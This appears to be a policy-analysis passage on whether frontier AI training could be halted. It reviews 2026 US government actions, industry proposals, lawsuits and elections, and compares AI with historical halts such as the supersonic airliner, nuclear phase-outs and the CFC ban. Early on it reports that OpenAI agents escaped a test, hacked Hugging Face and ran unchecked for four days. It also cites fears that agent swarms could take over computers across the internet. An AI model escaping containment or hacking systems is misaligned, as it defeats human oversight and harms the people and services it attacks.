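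A direct limit on training would probably have to come from Congress. Just Security points out that Trump's June order creates no mandatory licensing and argues that courts would quickly block a permit system with no plausible basis in existing law. Restrictions on publishing research would face a further obstacle because the US Constitution protects publication as speech.

In July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026), after OpenAI agents escaped from a test and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to Lieu's office, the agents operated unchecked on the internet for four days (*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had stopped training the model involved (Semafor).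 The company made that decision itself, and outsiders had no way to verify his statement.

The administration has kept its release framework secret. It reportedly finished the framework in early August, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which calls it voluntary "in name only". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) explains that in mid-October the administration had still not published the framework and outsiders did not know which models it covered. Critics worry about favoritism because a company that the government turns down has no published standard to cite and no way to appeal.

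### Was the order a show of strength or a feud?

Anthropic was an unusually easy target because the administration already disliked it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were not very frightened by the model and wanted to hurt a company they had been fighting for almost a year. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models that were about as good at hacking.

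If this reading is right, the events of June show that a government can punish a company it dislikes, but are much weaker evidence about companies it favors. The treatment of OpenAI counts against this reading, as does PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which describes an industry that had bet heavily on Trump and was reeling from the change in policy. Whatever influence the companies had in Washington, it did not protect them from that sudden change.

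However, the orders were much less disruptive than a halt would be. OpenAI gave up a few weeks of sales, and Anthropic could keep selling its older models. Rozenshtein also notes that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Officials who worry about that after a few days would find it much harder to maintain a halt for years.

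The claim that companies are too powerful has even less support in China. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have been the largest of its kind up to then.

### What AI company employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. It warns that automated AI research could make progress too fast for people to understand or control the results. It says that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of the whole frontier. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

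The statement, like Barnett and Scher's Off Switch, does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Its signers included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

OpenAI and Anthropic backed the statement as companies. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed with the pacing camp, although his chief scientist had signed the statement. He argued that superintelligence should not belong to a few institutions. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he and Nvidia's Jensen Huang both feared that concentrated control would weaken the United States and empower a small group of gatekeepers. A halt would raise the same worry, and would also let governments decide who could build more capable AI.

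### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei wrote that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He considers today's models a "gold mine of insight", so extra time would be useful. He also cites the recent acceleration and the Hugging Face attack as reasons to slow down. He fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

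The essay proposes three steps, which could overlap:

- **Embedded evaluators:** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and its training as well as its finished models.
- **Coordination among democracies:** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
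- **Global coordination:** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies.

Amodei ranks possible global agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test AI before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. The hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei compares this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with enough to deter an attack.

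The essay rejects a halt. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would instead take longer to make each new model safe.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but warns that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead over China without creating a serious security risk. With a lead of four to ten months, the plan's first two steps could provide only part of that time, and the rest would depend on an agreement with Beijing.

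### The endorsements and the releases that followed

Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei's rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX includes an AI lab, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. He also promised that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators and said it did not need to wait for a law before addressing safety. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

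Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Trump also objected to the idea. Berkowitz saw no similar change of mood in China.

The companies have not done well so far by the standard Sacks set. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 about a week later. On November 18, Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

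Those releases are an imperfect test because the companies had probably started work on most of these models before September, so any slowdown in training would show up later. Amodei had also called for slower growth in capabilities, which a company could achieve while still releasing many small updates. Still, nobody has pointed to a training run that a company delayed because of the essay.

There are good reasons to suspect self-interest. Large companies can afford evaluators and government testing more easily than new ones. An agreement to slow down would let the leaders keep their positions while spending less on training, which is one reason such agreements raise concerns under competition law. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose. In the same week, Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public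 in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. But OpenAI struggled to raise money that autumn, which would have made a sale difficult anyway.

Sacks has not been consistent either. In August he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers (Fortune, 2026). Two months earlier he had defended an order that imposed a license requirement on Anthropic overnight.

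Regulation can make a halt easier even if Amodei asked for it to gain an advantage rather than for safety. If evaluators can already watch a company's training runs when a government orders a halt, they can tell whether the company is obeying.

### Elections, bills and a lawsuit

November's elections suggest that AI companies have not captured American politics, since their money failed to buy the results they wanted. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, pro-safety groups did well, and strong AI legislation became much more likely. But AI did not seem to decide many votes outside some local races, so the results don't show that voters rejected the industry.

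Voters were clearer about data centers, siding against them the same day in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

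The table compares what these votes and the other main initiatives could do to frontier training.

| Initiative | What it would restrict | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Local ballot measures | New data centers in those places | Companies can build elsewhere and keep using existing sites |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, systems with listed "precursor" traits, and advanced development in general | Congress has not passed it, and Trump could veto it |
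| Lawsuit by Public Citizen and others | Further development of the most advanced models at five companies | A court would have to apply a consumer law in a new way |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Nothing directly; signers promise testing and shared alerts | No deadlines or common limits, and the largest AI powers are absent |
| UN Secretary-General's appeal | Nothing yet; it asks for a global framework within a year | Countries would have to negotiate and accept it |

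The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, comes closest to the halt discussed here. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the bill would cover systems people already use. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. If Trump vetoed either ban, supporters would need two-thirds of both houses, including many Republicans, to override him.

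On November 12, several nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's existing rules against unfair business practices. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits cite company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. Those warnings are awkward for the companies, but a judge may well think that a decision this large belongs to Congress.

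International declarations have been weaker. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call on November 9. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The United States, China and Meta did not sign. Neither did Google, although Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's more demanding plan two months before. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, appealed for a global framework on November 23 (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026), but he cannot compel any country to negotiate.

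### Will the hostility last?

Public anger at AI companies may not lead to limits on training. Opponents of data centers cite electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and a company could answer many of these complaints by paying for its own power plant. Amodei considers this opposition largely an outlet for wider economic fears about AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). If that is right, Congress could satisfy many voters with wage insurance or help for people who lose their jobs, without limiting training.

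Politicians also had a temporary reason to attack the industry. Berkowitz wrote 51 days before the midterms that legislators had suddenly realized they could benefit politically from cracking down. Some were begging the House speaker to keep Congress in session to act on AI. That incentive is weaker after an election, and companies will have two years to lobby the new members before the next one.

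Hostility to AI could also grow. The Hugging Face attack harmed few people directly, yet it led to a bill within days and helped persuade the head of a leading lab to call for a slowdown. If a worse incident happened, Congress would already have drafts of a ban. Local votes against data centers could help too, whatever the voters' reasons, because slower construction leaves fewer chips for governments to supervise in a later halt.

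## Have large civilian technologies been stopped after being called unstoppable?

Governments have abandoned or banned several large civilian technologies that officials and experts had called inevitable or indispensable, and some of these halts have lasted for decades. This history is evidence against a common argument against any halt on AI, that nobody has ever stopped a useful technology. The halts that most clearly failed involved software, which anyone with a computer could copy.

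Training frontier AI takes rare and expensive hardware, which makes it more like the technologies that governments stopped. But AI already brings in far more revenue than most of those technologies did, and a country that stopped developing it would have much more to fear from a rival that continued.

### The American supersonic airliner

In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the US government to developing a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that would fly faster than sound. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of Primack and von Hippel's 1974 book *Advice and Dissent*, reports that the aircraft industry, the aviation agencies and the Air Force saw it as "the next inevitable advance in commercial aviation". Britain and France were already developing Concorde, and the Soviet Union had its own project. American officials seem to have understood that the plane might be noisy and uneconomical,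 but they thought international competition left them no choice.

The planned weight of Boeing's supersonic plane more than doubled during design, to 750,000 pounds, and the expected sonic boom grew with it. A supersonic plane creates a shock wave along its whole route, which people hear as a bang across a strip tens of miles wide. In a 1964 test, the government exposed Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and only 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the noise.

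William Shurcliff, a physicist, co-founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and ran it from home in the evenings. In 1969 President Nixon ordered two reviews of the American supersonic airliner program. Both were unfavorable, and one recommended ending the program. Nixon continued it anyway, saying he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport.

Congress had approved money for the supersonic transport (SST) by wide margins for years. In 1970 the plane became an election issue, and in December the Senate voted against it. The decisive votes came in March 1971, when the House rejected further funding by 215 to 204 and the Senate by 51 to 46, despite pressure from the administration, labor and industry, according to *Senate Defeats SST*. Between the House and Senate votes, the transportation secretary warned that tens of thousands of workers would suffer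 and that the country would lose its leadership in aviation (Volpe (1971), in *Statement by Secretary of Transportation John A. Volpe*).

By then the program had cost $860 million, or about $1.1 billion including the cost of ending the contracts, according to *Supersonic flight*, a newspaper editorial from that month. Supporters tried to revive the program in May. They argued, according to HistoryNet, that it was foolish to give up after spending so much, when 26 airlines had ordered 122 of the planes. The Senate refused by 58 to 37 (*S.S.T. Vote*, The Press, 1971).

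Britain, France and the Soviet Union continued their supersonic airliner programs and gained little. Concorde was in service from 1976 to 2003, but only the British and French state airlines bought it, and it never came close to paying for itself, according to Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs*. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. The United States has never built a supersonic airliner, yet Boeing dominated the market for ordinary jets for decades.

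This case shows that a legislature can cancel a prestigious project in the middle of an international race. But Congress only withdrew a subsidy. Boeing could have continued with its own money and chose not to, whereas a halt on AI would have to stop companies from spending money they are eager to spend.

The 1973 American ban on civilian supersonic flight over land is a closer parallel because it applies to everyone. It has lasted more than 50 years, and the government is now trying to end it. An executive order told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to repeal the ban by December 3, 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The agency published its proposal on July 2, 2026, seven months after that deadline. The White House wants final noise standards by mid-2027 (Daleo, *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban*,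 2026).

The proposal would replace the ban with a limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot on the boom's pressure at ground level, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026). The booms over Oklahoma City averaged 1.3 pounds per square foot, almost 12 times the proposed limit. The FAA (2026) considers the ban outdated partly because pilots can now fly in ways that keep the boom from reaching the ground. If the rule takes effect, the ban will have ended largely because engineers found a way to avoid the booms that led to it.

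### Nuclear power in Austria, Italy and Germany

Austria spent more than 5 billion schillings (about €380 million) on its first nuclear power plant, at Zwentendorf, and finished it but never switched it on. The government, industry and the trade union leadership wanted to open it. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky called a referendum for November 5, 1978, expecting to win, but 50.5% of voters said no. Some no voters probably wanted to get rid of Kreisky, who had hinted that he might resign if he lost. Parliament banned nuclear power the following month, and it is still illegal.

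Italy had built four nuclear plants by the time the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) describes a 1987 referendum in which the anti-nuclear side won 70% to 80% of the vote on each of three questions. Italy had closed all four plants by 1990. A later government called this a terrible mistake that had cost more than €50 billion. It planned new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan.

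Germany abandoned nuclear power even though it had much more to lose. In 1975 Hans Filbinger, the premier of Baden-Württemberg, warned that the lights would start going out by the end of the decade without a planned nuclear plant at Wyhl. Protesters occupied the site, the plant was never built, and the blackouts he predicted did not happen. But other plants opened, and by 2010 nuclear power supplied more than a fifth of Germany's electricity. A center-left government had decided to phase it out slowly, and Angela Merkel's government had just extended the deadlines when the Fukushima disaster happened. Merkel reversed course within days, and the last reactors closed in April 2023.

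The owners of the German plants opposed the decision and won about €2.4 billion in compensation. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of the reactors added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The benefits, mainly less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, came to $0.2 billion. Germany kept to the halt even though, by this estimate, it did the country a good deal of harm.

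Other countries tried to abandon nuclear power and did not. After a referendum in 1980, Sweden's parliament promised to close every reactor by 2010, but six are still running. *Pathways into and out of Nuclear Power in Western Europe*, introduced by Kirchhof, compares Sweden with Austria, Denmark, West Germany and Italy, and one of its chapters credits the Swedish referendum with preserving nuclear power. Because parliament had allowed 30 years to close profitable plants, later governments had plenty of time to change their minds.

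The United States nearly stopped building nuclear reactors without deciding to. Safety rules became stricter, sometimes while a plant was under construction. AI Impacts reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Apart from two reactors in Georgia, the country has finished none that it started after 1978.

Opinion in Europe has shifted toward nuclear power since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. RANE's *New Energy and Climate Realities Prompt Europe to Revisit Nuclear Power* (2023) describes a pro-nuclear alliance of 16 countries and a Swedish plan for ten new reactors. In 2025 Germany stopped opposing equal treatment for nuclear and renewable energy in European law, according to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *Germany Drops Opposition To Nuclear Power*. Coda Story reports that Italy's government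 wants to return to nuclear power and argues that circumstances have changed since the country's two referendums. German operators are dismantling their old plants, so Germany would have to build new ones to return to nuclear power.

France kept using nuclear power and gets about 70% of its electricity from it. This made it easier for its neighbors to give up nuclear power, because they could buy French electricity. A rival that kept training frontier AI would instead make it harder for others to stop.

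### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard chemicals in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the science for more than a decade and said they had no good substitutes. Americans owned well over $100 billion worth of equipment that depended on CFCs, by the industry's count.

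In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol. It required them only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, but governments tightened it as the evidence grew. Rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

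The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join, much as MIRI's draft treaty would cut non-members off from AI chips. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and rich countries paid for much of their switch to substitutes.

Companies developed substitutes for CFCs partly because of regulatory pressure. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for alternatives around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely. It resumed the work in 1986, as limits became likely again, and in 1988 promised to stop making CFCs. If governments had waited for good substitutes before acting, they might have waited much longer.

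At least one group of producers violated the ban on CFC-11. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the chemical had been rising for about five years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell. The scientists found the violation by sampling air at stations far from any factory. Nobody can detect AI training that way, so inspectors would have to track chips and look for power use.

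CFCs are the best precedent here, because a profitable worldwide industry stopped making them and rival states cooperated. But governments also had measurements of the damage to the ozone layer that nearly every expert accepted, and they have no equivalent for AI.

### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Later that year the Princeton biologist Lee Silver argued in *Remaking Eden* that governments could not control reproductive genetics, because parents would want it and a global market would supply it. Almost 30 years later, nobody has shown that a cloned human exists. A company linked to a religious sect said in 2002 that it had produced one, but never offered proof.

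Dozens of countries ban reproductive cloning. The United States has no federal ban because Congress could not agree on whether it should also cover cloning embryos for research. Most scientists who fought the proposed laws wanted to protect that research, not to clone babies. The technique was also dangerous. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and few doctors would risk their careers on a procedure that failed so often. Almost nobody needed it, since infertile couples had other ways to have children.

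Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that can be passed on to later generations. The CRISPR editing method made this much easier after 2012. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a third edited child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China then made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos.

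*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) notes that countries barely pursue genetic changes to humans, even though the changes could make them more competitive, and that they hold back without a treaty. This is evidence against the idea that states always race for an advantage. But the advantage from genetic changes would take 20 years or more to appear, because the children have to grow up first, while a better AI model can be useful the day it is finished.

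One violation did not ruin the ban on gene editing, because three edited children pose no danger to anyone else, but a single successful violation might defeat a halt meant to prevent superintelligence. The gene-editing ban is also under some pressure. In 2025 a San Francisco start-up, Preventive, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

### Two failures and a brief success

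Until the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP for free, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Supporters printed PGP's source code as a book, which they could export legally, and people overseas scanned it into computers.

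The government tried another approach in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let officials obtain the keys. Hardly anybody bought it. American software companies complained that the export rules were losing them customers, and in 1999 researchers counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The government dropped most of the export rules in January 2000.

File sharing was easier to stop at first. Napster, which launched in 1999, let people copy music from each other's computers but kept the list of who had which song on its own servers. Record companies sued, and in July 2001 Napster shut down to comply with a court order. Its successors worked without a central list, so there was no single server to close. The American record industry took legal action against about 35,000 people over the next few years but hardly slowed the copying. Cheap legal downloads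 and streaming did more to reduce it.

The owner of a hosted AI model can switch it off, as Napster's owner could, but a published model spreads like the file-sharing programs that replaced Napster. Training a new frontier model differs from both PGP and file sharing because it requires a data center, which neither Zimmermann nor Napster's successors needed.

The recombinant DNA moratorium was brief because its organizers wanted it to be. In July 1974, a group of scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different species, since the results might spread disease. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California, agreed on safety precautions and allowed most of the work to resume, but kept the riskiest experiments off limits. The US government relaxed its rules in the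 following years as the feared accidents did not happen, and by 1982 patients could buy insulin made by altered bacteria.

This is the only case in which researchers stopped, worked out conditions and started again on schedule. It was also easy in some ways, because the field was small and nobody was making money from it yet.

### Technologies that people declined to pursue

These cases are well known because people argued about them in public. Grace lists many that drew less attention and concludes that "people make real choices about technology" and that the economic forces they act against are weaker than most people think. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Useful technologies can also take a long time to develop even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928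 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

Grace also questions whether economic forces favor dangerous AI. If a kind of AI would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else, building it is worth nothing to them. Somebody might still build it by mistake, or because they disagree about the danger, but then the way to stop them is to change their minds.

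AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, collects what it calls resisted technological temptations. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases in which someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not directly affect them. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that it has investigated:

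| Technology | Estimated value given up |
|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives, for COVID-19 alone |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year |

If these figures are roughly right, societies have passed up benefits on the scale of the AI industry. But the two largest figures are estimates of what might have happened, and those benefits would have gone to the general public. No investors were waiting for profits from geoengineering, and people lobby much harder to keep income they already have than to gain benefits they might receive.

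*Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, adds older examples, including mechanical sawmills in England, which inventors left alone for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Maas argues that we underestimate how often people hold back because we remember the technologies that arrived better than the plans that were abandoned. People also tend to assume afterward that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

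### What separates the successes from the failures

The table scores the cases on the same six features. The scores are rough judgments.

| Case | Result | Actors | Visible facilities | Substitutes | Profit already flowing | Rival states continued | Ease of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US supersonic airliner | Stopped since 1971 | One builder, one main funder | Yes | Good | No | Yes | Low |
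| Nuclear power, Austria | Stopped since 1978 | Few | Yes | Good | No | Yes | Low |
| Nuclear power, Italy | Stopped since 1990 | Few | Yes | Good | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Nuclear power, Germany | Stopped since 2023 | Few | Yes | Fair | Yes | Yes | Low |
| CFCs | Nearly all stopped by 2010 | Dozens of producers | Yes | Developed under pressure | Yes | No | Medium |
| Human cloning | No proven case | Many labs | No | Good | No | No | Medium |
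| Heritable gene editing | One known violator | Many labs | No | Good for most couples | No | No | Medium |
| Recombinant DNA | Paused for seven months, as planned | Many labs | No | Poor | No | No | High |
| Strong encryption | Controls failed | Many programmers | No | Poor | Yes | Yes | Very high |
| File sharing | Controls failed | Millions of users | Only Napster's | Poor at first | Little | Yes | Very high |
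| **Frontier AI training** | Undecided | Few | Yes | Partial | Yes, a great deal | Yes | Low; very high for published weights |

How easily a technology could be copied best matches whether the halt lasted. Both failures involved software that cost nothing to reproduce, while none of the lasting halts did. The next best match is whether people had substitutes. In every lasting halt, they still had another way to get most of what they wanted, or they gained one fairly soon. Visible facilities helped governments enforce some of the bans, but the bans on cloning and gene editing show that a ban can hold without them if the people able to break it mostly agree with it.

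CFCs and German nuclear power were profitable, which made them harder to stop, but both were still phased out. Countries have also stopped technologies that their competitors kept. Congress canceled the American supersonic airliner while Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, and Italy and Germany gave up nuclear power while neighboring France kept it.

Frontier AI training has three of the features that make a technology easier to stop. Few companies can do it, it requires large buildings full of rare chips, and nobody can copy those chips at home. Better algorithms could weaken all three by reducing the hardware that training requires.

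Existing models are a partial substitute for the better ones a halt would prevent. Under a narrow halt, people would keep the tools they already use, so they would give up less than Germany did when it closed working power plants. They would still lose what better models might have brought, such as new medicines, and no other technology is an obvious replacement for that.

The money AI companies already earn is a bigger obstacle to a halt than revenue was in any of the other cases. CFC producers could sell the replacement chemicals to the same customers, so DuPont lost little by switching to support restrictions. An AI company would accept a halt more easily if it could still make good money from its existing models.

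Compared with these cases, the biggest obstacle to halting AI is that a country that stopped would still be in danger if a rival continued. Concorde did Americans no harm after the United States cancelled its own supersonic airliner, and Germany could buy electricity from France after closing its reactors. If China kept training after an American halt, the United States would face either a more powerful rival or an uncontrolled AI. Among the successful cases, only CFCs would also have harmed everyone if a few large countries had continued, and stopping them took a treaty that nearly every country joined.

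Maas is cautious about AI for related reasons. Several conditions that helped people hold back technologies in the past seemed weak or absent for AI in 2022: a long development period with no profitable uses, control by a single institution, and public aversion. Public aversion has become much stronger since then, as the 2026 votes against data centers show, but commercial conditions have become less favorable to restraint.

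Ten cases are too few to prove any of this, especially since three concern nuclear power. Anyone who already knows the results can also find features that seem to explain them. AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching for examples of restraint. This method can show that restraint happens, but not how often. Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases in a similar way, and many still need investigation. A fairer test would list every technology that experts called inevitable in, say, 1960 and count how many arrived.

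Some of these technologies were also failing. The SST would probably have lost money, and there was never much demand for human clones. Without such cases, the evidence that governments can stop something profitable is mostly CFCs and the Italian and German nuclear reactors. That refutes the claim that governments never do this, but it doesn't tell us how likely a halt on AI would be to succeed.

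### Could a pause last too long?

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who is not the MIRI researcher of the same surname, raised the opposite concern, arguing that a pause on AI might never end. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose open-ended legal restrictions that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market.

Barnett notes that governments and scientists have lifted some moratoriums quickly, as with recombinant DNA, while others have turned into open-ended bans, as with human cloning. He expects a moratorium on AI to become open-ended for two reasons. First, nobody knows how to prove that an advanced AI system is safe, so a rule that requires proof could block new systems for decades. Second, chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, which would allow a sudden jump in capabilities once it ended. A longer pause would allow a larger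 jump, which would make governments more afraid to lift it.

His main example is Germany, where Merkel's government announced a three-month suspension for its oldest reactors after Fukushima, and they never reopened. The example is a little weaker than it looks, because Germany had already planned to phase out nuclear power before Merkel extended the deadlines. Still, it shows that a government can keep a halt in place after experts have concluded that the halt causes deaths.

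Barnett also thinks a very long pause would require something close to a world government. In 2023 he estimated that a training run of 10^24 FLOP cost about $1 million, and the price of computing has historically halved every two to three years. If a ban made hardware ten times as expensive, the price would therefore return to its original level in only about seven to ten years. After that, governments would have to monitor more and more people, and might eventually need a global police state. He compares the problem to tax havens, which survive although most governments would like to close them, because each haven profits from refusing to cooperate.

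One reader replied that people and states would almost certainly end a pause before accepting a police state. If so, the pause would collapse instead of lasting forever. The price calculation also assumes that chips keep improving at the usual rate, though the MIRI draft would restrict the research that improves them. David Manheim answered that regulators could approve particular systems as experts became confident in them, so a halt need not be all or nothing.

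Barnett's two fears are in tension, because if only a world government could sustain a long pause, a permanent one is unlikely unless such a government forms first. His argument is stronger against a halt of a few decades, which existing states might manage and which could still delay medical advances for everyone alive today. He accepts that a pause would give researchers more time for safety work, but thinks each extra year would help less while the downsides grew.

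The cases suggest that the wording of a halt matters. Berg's group asked for a conference in the same letter that asked scientists to stop, so everyone knew when they would reconsider. The American rule on supersonic flight banned speed instead of noise, so manufacturers had little reason to develop a quieter plane. The rule stayed in force for half a century. A halt on AI could include a review date and funding for the research needed to meet its conditions, though someone would first have to decide what a model must do to pass.
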